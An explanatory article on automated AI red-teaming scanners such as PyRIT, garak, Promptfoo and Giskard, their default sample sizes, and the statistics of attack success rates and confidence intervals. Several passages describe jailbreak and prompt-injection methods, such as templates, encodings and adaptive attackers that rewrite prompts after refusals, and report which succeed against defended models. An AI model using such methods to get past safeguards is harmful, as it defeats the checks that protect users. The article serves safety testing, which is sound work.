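# Small default sample sizes in AI safety scanners and what their results show about robustness

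## What a safety scanner measures

A safety scanner is a program that sends adversarial prompts to an AI system, judges the replies and summarises the results. Developers use scanners to find out how a chatbot, or an application that relies on one, might produce something harmful, such as a scam email or another customer's bank balance. Scanners automate part of red teaming, the practice of attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. Free scanners include NVIDIA's garak, Microsoft's PyRIT and a scan from the testing company Giskard.

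A scan usually reports an attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of scored attempts that succeeded. The strength of a low ASR as evidence of robustness depends on which attacks the scan included and how many. Scans often include few attacks. According to Microsoft's *Scenarios*, most of PyRIT's ready-made scans take at most four test items from each dataset by default.

### From objective to percentage

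A scan needs a target, which is the model or application under test, and a set of objectives. An objective is a plain, undisguised statement of the harmful thing the test tries to get the target to do. Some scanners take their objectives from fixed public lists. Giskard's *How the Scan Works* describes another method, in which the user writes a sentence about the application and a language model writes attacks to suit it. A bank's chatbot may do well on a public list and still give investment advice that the bank forbids, because no objective on the list covers it.

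Many targets refuse an undisguised objective, so the scanner presents it through an attack technique. A common technique is to insert the objective into a template, which is a reusable text. *PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024) describes a library of these templates, which usually have a placeholder for the prompt. Other techniques put the objective into Morse code or a simple cipher, or hold a conversation over several turns in which a second model plays the attacker and adapts each message to the target's last reply. According to Microsoft's reference pages, PyRIT stores objectives separately from techniques and combines every selected technique with every objective. Most of its scans also send each objective without a technique, as a baseline.

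The target then replies. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can draw a refusal one time and compliance the next. For this reason garak requests several replies to each prompt; its developers write in the *FAQ* that "a single test isn't very informative". Further replies to an identical prompt are called repeats (generations in garak). An attempt is one objective, presented by one technique and answered once.

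The last component is the judge, the rule or model that labels each reply as a successful or failed attack. Some judges search for keywords and others are language models that read the whole conversation, but all of them make mistakes. If a judge produces a score, the scanner needs a cut-off. The default in garak is 0.5, according to its *Scan evaluation*, and any reply that scores 0.5 or higher counts as a successful attack.

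A sample run in garak's *Reading the results* shows the scanner's output for 20 replies from GPT-2, an old and small language model. One keyword judge flagged three replies, so its line is marked FAIL, with 17 of 20 passing and a failure rate of 15%. Another keyword judge passed all 20. The two lines together report 40 results from the same 20 replies.

### Forty attempts, four objectives

In an invented example, a scan combines each of 4 objectives with each of 5 templates, giving 20 different prompts. The scanner sends each prompt twice, for a total of 40 attempts. The table shows the number of successes out of two for each prompt.

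| Objective | Template 1 | Template 2 | Template 3 | Template 4 | Template 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scam email | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 10 |
| Threatening letter | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 10 |
| Fake news story | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 of 10 |
| Computer virus | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 10 |
| Total | 0 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 6 of 40 |

The ASR is 6 out of 40, or 15%. The result of one attempt helps predict the results of others, but someone who sees "n = 40" will probably assume the attempts are independent, like coin tosses. Once the fake news story has got through under template 3, a second success with the same prompt is likely, and so is some success with the same objective under another template.

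Changing one objective could change the score substantially. If the scanner had drawn another objective as well defended as the scam email instead of the fake news story, the count would have been 2 out of 40, or 5%. If it had drawn another objective as weakly defended as the fake news story instead of the scam email, the count would have been 10 out of 40, or 25%. Each objective accounts for a quarter of the score and each template for a fifth. More repeats would not change those shares. With 200 repeats, the scan would make 4,000 attempts but still cover only four objectives and five templates.

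ASR also depends on the denominator. Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming Agent* describes a hosted tool based on PyRIT that divides successful attacks by total attacks, as ASR is defined above. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out that the figure published in research papers is typically the share of attack goals (objectives) met, and that studies differ in what counts as meeting a goal. If one success in ten attempts is enough, the invented scan broke 2 of 4 objectives, an ASR of 50%. *The Great Pretender* (2026) considers the opposite rule, under which a request counts only if all attempts at it succeed. That rule gives 10% when applied to the 20 prompts and zero when applied to the four objectives. All these figures are correctly calculated from the same 40 replies.

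This has misled researchers as well as casual users. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examine a study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack and 31% for a rival one. The rival attack had only one reply per objective, while the study's own attack had 392, from which a scoring model picked the most promising for the judge.

Unfinished attempts matter less, but they can also change the result. DefectDojo, a platform that imports PyRIT results, treats an attack that never completed as no evidence about the target and records it separately from a refusal. If ten of the 34 failures in the invented scan were dropped connections, leaving them out would raise the ASR from 15% to 20%.

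### Three questions for one percentage

People use an attack success rate (ASR) to answer at least three questions, and the invented scan is much more useful for the first than for the others.

The target failed in 15% of attempts with these prompts, if the judge was right. Chouldechova and colleagues call this a descriptive statement, which needs no assumptions about prompts that nobody sent. Giskard advises its users to read their results the same way: "A pass rate is a sample, not a risk measurement." A 95% pass rate means that the target passed 95% of the scenarios generated in that run.

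Another question is how the target would do on all prompts of this kind. The four objectives and five templates are then a sample from a larger collection, and the result depends partly on which ones were chosen. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for ordinary AI benchmarks in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They call performance on the fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance across the wider universe of similar questions "generalized accuracy". Generalized accuracy is more uncertain, according to NIST's *New Report*, because different questions might have been selected from that universe. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the fixed set even when it is unclear which is better in general.

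The phrase "of this kind" also needs a definition. Chouldechova and colleagues want evaluators to specify in advance the distribution of harmful requests they care about. If the scanner drew its four objectives at random from a list of 400, the result is weak evidence about that list. It is no evidence about self-harm or medical advice if the list contains neither.

An average success rate across templates doesn't show whether a determined attacker would get through. An attacker who noticed that template 3 worked in half its attempts would drop the other four, and could also keep trying. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 independent attempts.

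Real attempts are seldom independent with a constant chance of success. Anthropic's figures for its model Claude Opus 4.6, as reported by VentureBeat, concern prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the breach rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If every attempt had independently had a 17.8% chance of success, almost no cases would have held out for 200 attempts, yet about a fifth did, so some cases were evidently much harder to break than others. In a restricted coding environment, the same kind of attack failed in all 200 attempts. The first-attempt figure alone would have been a poor guide to how much persistence an attack needed or how much the settings differed. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) treats single-attempt,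 multi-attempt and multi-turn ASR as measures of different things, which should not be combined into one robustness curve unless the attacks, judges and sampling rules match.

Scans with fixed templates are weakest at measuring robustness to attackers who adapt. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, on 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed disguises such as ciphers and role-play succeeded at a rate of 0.2% or less over roughly 50,000 attempts, according to AI4I (2026), the institute whose laboratory built the testing tool. Almost all of the confirmed successes came from attacks in which an attacking model rewrote its prompt after each refusal, usually within one or two rewrites. Together the two tested models produced more than 2,300 confirmed harmful replies. A scan with only fixed templates would have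 given both an almost perfect score, even over 50,000 attempts. The software developer Willison (2026) similarly concludes that the failure of some 6,000 attempts in a prompt-injection test does not guarantee that a more sophisticated attack would fail.

### Finding a flaw and estimating a rate

For some purposes, the size of the scan hardly matters. If a developer wants to know whether the target can ever write a threatening letter on request, one success is enough to show that it can, provided that a person reads the reply and agrees with the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues note that much red teaming serves as this sort of "existence proof" and does not attempt measurement. The tester also doesn't have to sample attacks evenly, and will find flaws faster by going straight for the most likely weak spot.

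According to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, garak marks a result FAIL if even one reply is undesirable, regardless of the failure rate. In their FAQ, its developers answer "No" to the question of whether the results have scientific validity, explaining that scores from different probes (garak's sets of test prompts) share no common scale.

A scan can find a failure without showing how often the target fails, and a run of refusals does not establish that it never fails. In the invented scan, a developer can act on the fake news story under template 3 the same day. The row of zeros beside the scam email is much harder to use, because it shows only that five templates failed twice each. The target may reliably refuse to help with scams, or a sixth template or a third reply to one of the same prompts might have worked. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a target can refuse a request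 once and still give unsafe replies when somebody sends the same request again.

A count of zero failures is even less informative when the scanner ran no scenarios. Giskard gives a schematic report in which one category shows no failures in 20 scenarios and another shows none because the scan ran no scenarios in it. The failure column looks the same in both cases, so Giskard tells users to read the number of scenarios first.

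### Sampling error and bias

When a scan is used to estimate a rate, the estimate can be wrong because of sampling error or bias. Sampling error comes from chance, both in which four objectives the scan used and in which reply the target happened to give. It raises the ASR in some scans and lowers it in others, and it shrinks as the number of independent draws grows. Bias shifts the ASR in the same direction every time. For example, if all the templates are old and public and the target's developer has trained the model to resist them, the ASR will understate how often a newer attack could succeed, however many of those templates the scanner sends.

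A confidence interval shows the uncertainty due to sampling error. It is a range computed by a method that, over many repeated samples, would contain the true rate in a stated share of cases, usually 95%. A small scan gives a wide interval. The calculation must also match how the scan drew its sample. A formula that treats the 40 attempts as independent draws will generally give too narrow a range for the target's performance on other objectives and templates, because the attempts vary less than independent draws would.

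An interval of this kind doesn't correct for bias, which is why Chouldechova and colleagues worry more about bias than about sampling error. Their examples include a published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts, one of which asks for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that compliance would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten prompts in the set's political activities category. Seven were borderline and two were harmless. Answering the harmless prompts still raises a model's ASR. Adding more prompts of the same quality would narrow the interval, but the rate would still be too high.

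## What the scanners run by default

A scanner run with its default settings uses the number of objectives, techniques and repeats that its developers chose. These defaults vary widely. The general-purpose scan in Microsoft's PyRIT makes 84 attempts (the count is explained below), while the default configuration of an NVIDIA service built on garak sends about 79,070 requests.

### PyRIT's limit of four

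PyRIT comes with ten ready-made scans. In Microsoft's list from mid-2026, eight of them take at most four objectives from each dataset. Of the other two, a scan for encoded text takes three, and a benchmark for comparing attacking models takes eight.

The limit applies to each dataset separately, so scans with more datasets are larger. The "rapid response" scan can take 28 objectives, four from each of seven datasets on subjects such as hate, violence and misinformation. Microsoft's *Source code for pyrit.scenario.scenarios.airt.content_harms* sets the same limit for a scan of the same seven datasets. An adaptive scan also starts from these 28 objectives and tries up to three techniques on each, mostly choosing the ones that have worked best so far.

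The encoding scan combines three slurs and three snippets of malicious web code with 17 encodings, which gives at least 102 attempts from six pieces of text. The malware scan is the smallest of the ten. It uses one technique, a conversation over several turns, so its four objectives produce four conversations, plus four undisguised requests if the baseline runs.

PyRIT applies this limit only to its ready-made scans, and users can raise it from the command line. According to Microsoft's reference pages for version 0.14.0, the underlying setting is blank by default, so a custom scan uses the whole dataset unless its developer sets a limit.

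PyRIT draws objectives at random for each new scan, but an interrupted scan resumes with its original objectives. Microsoft's command-line guide, *PyRIT Scan*, lists parallel requests, retries and labels among the settings users can override, but not a random seed, the number that makes a program repeat the same random choices. Two people who run the same default scan on the same model can therefore test entirely different objectives. Even so, Microsoft's *PyRIT Scanner* recommends the scan command for "reproducible runs" and for the automatic checks that software teams run whenever their code changes.

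### From four objectives to 84 attempts

The general-purpose scan, RedTeamAgent, draws four objectives from HarmBench, a published collection of harmful requests. Microsoft's *Common Scenario Parameters* gives "easy" as the default group of techniques but names only a few of them. *Run AI Red Teaming Agent locally (preview)*, Microsoft's guide to a related tool, labels 20 techniques as easy, and all 20 are available in RedTeamAgent. Applying 20 techniques to four objectives makes 80 attempts, and the baseline adds the four undisguised requests, for a total of 84.

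Most of the 20 techniques only change how the text is written. They put it into Morse code or a simple cipher, insert spaces between the letters, or swap letters for similar-looking symbols. One of the 20 is a jailbreak prompt, which is written to persuade the target not to refuse. RedTeamAgent has five more techniques, some of them adaptive, but doesn't use them by default. The default techniques are therefore mostly fixed text changes, which hardly ever worked on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 in the test described earlier.

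A total of 84 is also less thorough than it sounds, because each technique has only four results. A technique's measured success rate can therefore only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%.

PyRIT's separate jailbreak scan inserts four objectives into templates. Microsoft describes these as "various single-turn jailbreak templates" and gives no number, so the documentation doesn't show how many attempts the scan makes. Microsoft leaves the undisguised baseline out of this scan because of the "large set of templates/strategies", so the scan probably uses many templates for its four objectives.

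### A score of 0% from two requests

Microsoft's guide to scan settings includes a sample report with the line "Overall Success Rate: 0%", based on two attempts. The example sets the limit at two objectives, down from four, and PyRIT sent both to OpenAI's GPT-4o without disguising them. The judge found that neither attempt succeeded. A target that complied with half of all such requests would produce the same report a quarter of the time.

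The report gives the number of attempts on the line above the success rate, but it gives no uncertainty interval for the rate. It does give a standard error, a measure of sampling uncertainty, for the judge's accuracy, which Microsoft measured at 87.85%, plus or minus 1.64 percentage points.

According to a comment in the code for this example, the default techniques will run as well as the baseline, but the sample report, from development version 0.12.1, includes only the baseline. The count of 84 assumes that a scan with no named techniques uses the default group, as described in the reference pages for version 0.14.0. If the older version ran only the baseline, as its sample report suggests, the same default scan would have made only four attempts.

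A second sample report in the guide adds Base64, a standard way of encoding data as plain characters. It lists two baseline results and two Base64 results, again with an overall success rate of 0%. It also counts four unique objectives, so each result came from a different request. Microsoft recommends using the baseline to calculate how much each technique raises the success rate, but in this example any difference between the baseline and Base64 success rates could have come from the objectives instead.

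PyRIT 0.14.0 returns the success rate as a whole-number percentage, so a larger scan with one success in 300 attempts would report a rate of 0%.

### Ten prompts per category, or five per plugin

Microsoft's AI Red Teaming Agent, which uses PyRIT's attacks, has a larger default when a developer runs it locally. According to a July 2025 version of Microsoft's guide, it sends ten prompts in each of four risk categories: violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. All 40 prompts are undisguised, because the agent applies no attack technique unless the user names one. Microsoft has up to 100 objectives available in each category, of which the default uses ten.

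A user who adds all three of the agent's ready-made groups of techniques runs five techniques on the same 40 prompts, or 240 attempts including the baseline. The group names are confusing because "easy" covers three techniques here (Base64, Morse code and flipped text) but 20 in the guide's longer table.

The agent produces a scorecard of success rates by category and by technique, without confidence intervals. With the default ten prompts, one success raises the rate for one technique in one category from 0% to 10%. Every rate in the guide's sample scorecard is 0.00.

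Microsoft's *Run AI Red Teaming Agent in the cloud* recommends the cloud version for a fuller analysis before a system goes into use, but gives no default number of prompts.

Promptfoo, an open-source testing tool, has a plugin for each type of problem, such as hate speech or the disclosure of private data. Each plugin writes five test prompts by default, according to Promptfoo's undated guide, *Red team Configuration*. Twenty plugins would write 100 prompts, but only five would test each type of problem. A bank that adds its own rule against investment advice gets five prompts for that rule unless it asks for more.

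Promptfoo's default techniques are more demanding than PyRIT's. Besides sending each prompt unchanged, it chains several published jailbreak methods together and uses an attacking agent that learns from earlier attempts. This makes its five prompts per plugin hard to compare with PyRIT's four objectives. Testing a few objectives with an adaptive attack may reveal more than encoding them in Morse code, but it still covers very few requests.

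The default techniques don't include Promptfoo's library of 67 jailbreak templates. Promptfoo's *Jailbreak Templates Strategy* dates the attacks to 2022 and 2023 and warns that they don't cover modern prompt injection. When a user turns the library on, Promptfoo applies one template to each test prompt. The guide doesn't specify how Promptfoo chooses the template or whether it chooses again for each prompt. A plugin's five prompts therefore test at most five of the 67 templates, and only one if Promptfoo chooses once for the whole set. Users can ask for more templates per prompt, which multiplies the length of the scan. With ten templates, for example, five prompts become 50.

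### Giskard's random budget

Giskard's scan has no overall limit on test cases by default. It consists of several generators, each of which writes test cases for one kind of problem and applies its own limit. The scan becomes small when the user sets a total, such as the 20 test cases used in the examples in Giskard's *Tune a Scan Run*.

Giskard then divides the total among the generators by picking one at random for each test case, as if rolling a die. Giskard's *Customize a Scan* calls this a multinomial draw. The scan skips any generator that is never picked.

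If a scanner randomly assigned 20 test cases among ten equally likely generators, each would get two on average, but any given generator would have about a 12% chance of getting none (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12). In nearly four out of five scans, at least one of the ten would get none.

Giskard warns that if the total number of test cases is too low, the scan never tests some kinds of problem, and the report "looks cleaner than your agent is". The company recommends 20 test cases only to check that the set-up works and that the description of the application is specific enough. Giskard's *Your First Scan* likewise tells users to keep the number tiny while they experiment and to raise it for a real run.

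Unlike PyRIT, Giskard fixes the random seed at 42. Running the scan again with the same settings requests the same test cases, which helps developers check whether a change to the application made a difference. The target's replies and the judge's verdicts can still vary. Giskard advises users who want a proper comparison to save the test cases and send exactly those again.

A fixed seed also determines which generators the scan draws, so when the total is small, every run can leave out the same ones. If the prompt-injection generator is left out, a developer could run the scan daily for a month and see no prompt-injection failures without ever having tested for them. Changing the seed or raising the total would help.

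Other settings can also improve the score without any change to the target. One excludes attacks whose datasets don't permit commercial use. Giskard warns that the same application scores better with this setting on because it faces fewer attacks.

### NVIDIA's 79,070 requests

NVIDIA's auditor, the service built on garak, runs a large scan by default. NVIDIA's *Create an Auditor Configuration* puts the default at approximately 79,070 requests, about 940 times the 84 attempts in PyRIT's general-purpose scan. The configuration, dated March and April 2026, is set to collect three replies to each prompt. If every prompt accounts for three requests, the scan contains roughly 26,000 different prompts.

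The configuration lists 30 probes and probe families. Some test for slurs, bullying or malware, and others test whether the target reproduces newspaper articles, recommends software packages that don't exist or gives out Windows product keys. Only some of the 79,070 requests would be relevant to a developer who cares about one kind of harm.

Even this scan uses reduced versions of some tests. Its default probe for jailbreaks collected from the internet uses a subset of the library, and the full version is optional. Its default probe for AutoDAN, an attack that generates jailbreak prompts automatically, sends previously generated prompts, and the version that generates new ones is optional. So although the auditor's default has far more prompts than PyRIT's, it shares some of the weakness of fixed attacks against a well-defended model.

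Developers can also run garak directly. NVIDIA's *CLI reference for garak*, which covers a pre-release of version 0.17.2 from October 2026, lists options for the random seed and the number of repeats but gives no default for the repeats. It lists no option for limiting the number of prompts per probe.

Of the tools described here, only garak is documented as reporting a confidence interval by default. It uses the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the results already collected, recalculates the rate for each sample and reports the range that contains most of those rates. Garak computes an interval only when there are enough results, and users can change the minimum. The smallest samples, which have the most uncertainty, may therefore be reported without an interval.

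### The defaults side by side

A dash marks a setting for which the guides named above give no default.

| Scanner | Version or date | Objectives | Techniques or templates | Repeats | Random seed | Interval for the ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyRIT, general-purpose scan | 0.14.0, mid-2026 | 4 | 20 "easy" techniques and the baseline | One reply per prompt | None; new draw for each scan | None in the sample report (0.12.1) |
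| PyRIT, rapid response | Mid-2026 | Up to 28 | A default group chosen from 10 | – | None; new draw for each scan | – |
| PyRIT, jailbreak scan | Mid-2026 | 4 | Templates, number not given | – | None; new draw for each scan | – |
| PyRIT, encoding scan | Mid-2026 | 6 | 17 encodings | – | None; new draw for each scan | – |
| PyRIT, adversarial benchmark | Mid-2026 | 8 | A "light" group chosen from 9 | – | None; new draw for each scan | – |
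| AI Red Teaming Agent, local | July 2025 | 40 | Baseline only | One reply per prompt | – | None in the sample scorecard |
| Promptfoo | Undated | 5 per plugin | Unchanged prompts, chained jailbreaks and a learning attacker | – | – | – |
| Giskard | Undated | No overall limit | Depends on the generator | – | 42 | – |
| NVIDIA's auditor | March–April 2026 | About 79,070 requests in total | 30 probes and families of probes | Three replies per prompt | None | – |
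| garak | 0.17.2 pre-release, October 2026 | Depends on the probe | Depends on the probe | – | Optional | Yes, if there are enough results |

### Defaults and actual use

Documentation that matches the code shows what a scanner does by default, but not how many people keep the default settings. The guides from Microsoft, Promptfoo, Giskard and NVIDIA contain no figures on this, and download counts wouldn't show it either because they only count installations.

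Many people probably keep the defaults. Microsoft presents its scanner as the main way to run security assessments with PyRIT, and writes that the ready-made scans "should take almost no effort to run with default values". Scans that start automatically after every code change seem especially likely to keep their original settings, because nobody has to look at them again. But Giskard tells its users to raise the default, and Promptfoo advises adjusting the number of tests for each plugin according to its importance. Professional testers probably follow this advice.

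Some users will run fewer attempts than the default because they copy an example from the documentation. PyRIT's sample report uses two objectives instead of four. One example for the AI Red Teaming Agent uses one objective per category instead of ten, which gives 20 attempts in total with four techniques and the baseline. NVIDIA's demonstration of its auditor runs two probes.

A published result that names the scanner but not the settings is therefore hard to interpret. "PyRIT found an attack success rate of 0%" could be based on two undisguised requests, the default scan's 84 attempts, or a custom scan of a whole dataset.

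## How wide the uncertainty is at default sizes

A scan in which all four attack attempts fail doesn't rule out a 50% success rate. Several formulas can turn a count like this into a range of plausible success rates, but at default scan sizes the ranges differ considerably. The most familiar formula doesn't work when no attempt succeeds.

The calculations here treat attempts as independent throughout, which usually understates the uncertainty, and assume that the judge labels every reply correctly.

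### The binomial model

Suppose every attempt has the same chance p of success, whatever happens in the others. The number of successes k in n attempts then follows the binomial distribution:

P(k successes) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n attempts succeed. If p is 25% and the scan makes four attempts, it will report an ASR of 0% in 32% of runs, 25% in 42%, 50% in 21%, and more than 50% in the remaining 5%. Two people could therefore scan the same target correctly, with one reporting 0% and the other 50%.

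A confidence interval works in the other direction, from the observed count back to the values of p that could plausibly have produced it.

### Four intervals for one success in four attempts

Take a scan with one success in four attempts, an observed rate of 25%.

The normal approximation relies on the central limit theorem, a result in probability by which the average of many independent draws roughly follows a bell-shaped (normal) curve. If r is the observed rate, the 95% interval is

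r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n)

The square root is the standard error, and 95% of a normal curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. Here the standard error is 0.217, so the interval runs from −17% to 67%. The part below 0% is meaningless because a success rate can't be negative.

The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, also uses the normal curve, but it doesn't take the standard error from the observed rate. It works out the standard error that each possible true rate would produce, and keeps every rate that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors from the observed one. For 95% confidence the result is

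(k + 1.92)/(n + 3.84) ± 1.96 × √(k(n − k)/n + 0.96)/(n + 3.84)

One success in four gives an interval of 4.6% to 70%, or 37% plus or minus 33 points. The centre has moved from the observed 25% towards 50%, and the limits always stay between 0% and 100%.

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution directly. Its lower limit L is the true rate at which k or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit U is the rate at which k or fewer would. For one success in four:

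1 − (1 − L)^4 = 0.025, so L = 0.6%

(1 − U)^4 + 4U(1 − U)^3 = 0.025, so U = 81%

Statisticians call this interval exact because it contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. This guarantee makes the interval wider.

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, which describes what the tester believed about p before the scan. With a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, the belief after the scan follows a Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) distribution. The interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of that distribution. One success in four gives Beta(2, 4) and an interval from 5.3% to 72%. Given the prior, there is a 95% probability that p lies in this range. The other three intervals don't support that statement, because their 95% refers to how often the method's intervals would contain p over many repeated scans.

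The table adds a scan with no success in four attempts and the invented scan from earlier, with 6 successes in 40.

| Result | Normal approximation | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 49% | 0% to 60% | 0.5% to 52% |
| 1 of 4 | −17% to 67% | 4.6% to 70% | 0.6% to 81% | 5.3% to 72% |
| 6 of 40 | 3.9% to 26% | 7.1% to 29% | 5.7% to 30% | 7.2% to 29% |

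With 40 attempts, the methods give nearly the same range, although the normal approximation's is a few points lower. With four attempts, the ranges differ more, but all of them are very wide.

If the true success rate is 10%, a scan of four attempts records no successes 66% of the time. The normal approximation then gives a 95% interval of 0% to 0%, which excludes the true rate. Across all possible results, the normal-approximation interval contains the true rate in only 34% of scans, compared with 95% for the Wilson and Bayesian intervals and more than 99% for Clopper–Pearson.

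The Wilson interval also has low coverage at some true rates. If the true rate is just under 4.6%, a single success in four produces an interval that starts above it, and coverage falls to 83%. In those cases the interval overstates the danger, which is the less harmful mistake in a safety test.

### When no attack succeeds

With zero successes, r(1 − r) is 0, so the standard error is 0 and the normal approximation gives an interval of 0% to 0%. This happens at any sample size, so zero successes in NVIDIA's 79,070 requests would give the same interval as zero successes in two. A plain bootstrap, the resampling method that garak uses, has the same defect, because resampling a set of failures can only produce failures.

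The binomial model gives a usable answer. If the true rate is p, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the highest p at which this would still happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For four attempts, the fourth root of 0.05 is 0.47, so the bound is 53%. Any true rate up to 53% would produce four straight failures at least one time in 20, so the scan can't rule it out at the usual standard. The bound doesn't imply that the true rate is probably near 53%.

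When p is small, it is close to 3/n, a well-known shortcut called the "rule of three". Taking logarithms of the first equation gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to safety benchmarks.

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound | Shortcut 3/n | Where the count occurs |
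|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 150% | The sample report in Microsoft's guide to PyRIT |
| 4 | 53% | 75% | One technique in PyRIT's general-purpose scan |
| 5 | 45% | 60% | One Promptfoo plugin |
| 10 | 26% | 30% | One risk category in the AI Red Teaming Agent |
| 40 | 7.2% | 7.5% | All four of the agent's categories |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% | Twenty Promptfoo plugins |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% | The smallest clean scan with a bound below 1% |

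The shortcut fails at the smallest default sizes, where p isn't small. It gives an impossible upper bound of 150% for two attempts and overstates the bound by 22 percentage points for four. It always overestimates, but by 40 attempts the error is too small to matter. The shortcut applies only when there are no successes. One success in 40 attempts raises the upper bound from 7.2% to 11.3%.

The bound for a pooled total can be much tighter than the bounds for its parts. A hundred failed attempts from 20 Promptfoo plugins put the average rate across the 20 problems below 3.0%, but the bound for each plugin is still 45%. In PyRIT's general-purpose scan, 84 failures would give a bound of 3.5% overall, if the attempts were independent, and 53% for each technique.

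Larger benchmarks give much tighter upper bounds on the rate of harmful replies. Kaur calculates that if a model gives no harmful reply to the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, the bound is 0.57%, or about one in 174. For a suite of 2,100 items, it is 0.14%. Kaur advises publishing the bound instead of just reporting that there were no harmful outputs. Testers can calculate one for any number of attempts, using only the counts of attempts and harmful outputs that they already have.

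### One limit or two

The 53% in the table and the 60% that Clopper–Pearson gave for the same four failures are both correct. The 53% is a one-sided bound, which allows a 5% risk that the true rate is higher. The 60% is the upper limit of a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% risk that the true rate is above the upper limit and a 2.5% risk that it is below the lower one. With no successes, the lower limit is 0% and the true rate can't be below it, so the 60% is effectively a one-sided 97.5% bound.

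A one-sided bound suits a clean scan, where the only question is how high the rate might be. A two-sided interval suits a scan with some successes, where the true rate could be lower or higher than observed. Standard software usually gives the two-sided version, so a report should state which one it used. The choice of method changes the upper limit. *NetInjectBench* (2026), which tests AI agents that manage computer networks against hidden malicious instructions, reports that one defence allowed no unsafe action in 240 attack scenarios, with a Wilson upper limit of 1.58%. For the same result, the exact two-sided limit is 1.53% and the exact one-sided bound is 1.24%.

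When no attacks succeed, doubling the number of attempts roughly halves the upper bound on the attack success rate (ASR), but halving the width of a two-sided interval around an ASR of 15% takes about four times as many attempts. The Wilson interval is 7% to 29% for 6 successes in 40 attempts and 10% to 21% for 24 in 160.

### Are the bounds too pessimistic?

A bound of 53% may look absurd, because few people would expect a well-defended commercial model to comply with half of all Morse-code requests. A Bayesian analysis can include that expectation as a prior. For example, a tester whose prior is Beta(1, 19), with a mean success rate of 5%, is already 95% sure before the scan that the rate is below 14.6%. After four failed attempts, that bound falls to 12.2%. The tester is right to quote 12.2% if the prior is right, but nearly all of the reassurance comes from the prior rather than the scan.

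The uniform prior has the opposite problem. It assumes an average success rate of 50%, which has a large effect when there is so little data. After no successes in four attempts, the updated average is still 17%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, prefer the uniform prior anyway, because an informative prior is hard to justify and can introduce bias. They tested it on simulated models whose true scores were concentrated in a narrow range, which the uniform prior matches poorly. The Bayesian intervals were wider than necessary, but this problem faded fairly quickly as the data grew.

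### The dispute over the normal approximation

The CLT in that paper's title is the central limit theorem, and the paper's main target is a recommendation by Evan Miller of Anthropic. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) argues that researchers should treat evaluations as experiments. He recommends reporting the number of questions and the standard error beside each score, and using the central limit theorem to calculate the standard error. He considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimate is complicated.

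Miller attaches the condition that the evaluation has "a large number of questions". He doesn't give a minimum, but his guidance was not meant for samples as small as four attempts. The evaluations in his examples have between 164 and 9,622 questions, and he calculates that a new evaluation should have at least 1,000 to reliably detect a three-point difference between two models.

Bowyer and colleagues agree that scores need error bars and that the theorem works for benchmarks with thousands of items. They worry that benchmarks are getting smaller as they become more specialised and expensive. FrontierMath, a set of about 300 very hard mathematics problems, has 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems.

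The study tested the methods on simulated evaluations, where the true success rate was known. It drew 100 true rates evenly from between 0% and 100%, and for each rate it generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), for a total of 80,000 simulated evaluations. It then counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. The 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained it only 92.5% of the time at 100 items, and less often in smaller sets. The bootstrap also did badly, even with 10,000 resamples. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to 95% at every size, while the Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

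The same faults appeared in real results. On a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions and a mathematics competition with 15, some normal-approximation intervals had zero width and others extended below 0% or above 100%.

The 2.5-point shortfall at 100 items is an average over true rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%, but scanners often test targets with rates near zero, where the normal approximation is far worse. If the true rate is 1%, a scan of 100 attempts records no successes 37% of the time and then reports an interval of zero width, so coverage is about 63%. The same happens with 1,000 attempts at a true rate of 0.1%. Coverage depends on the expected number of successes, which is one in both cases, so "a few hundred datapoints" isn't a safe threshold for rare failures. Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a size above which the normal approximation is always sound. They answer the objection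 that it is usually good enough by pointing out that the alternatives are just as easy to run and no worse on large samples.

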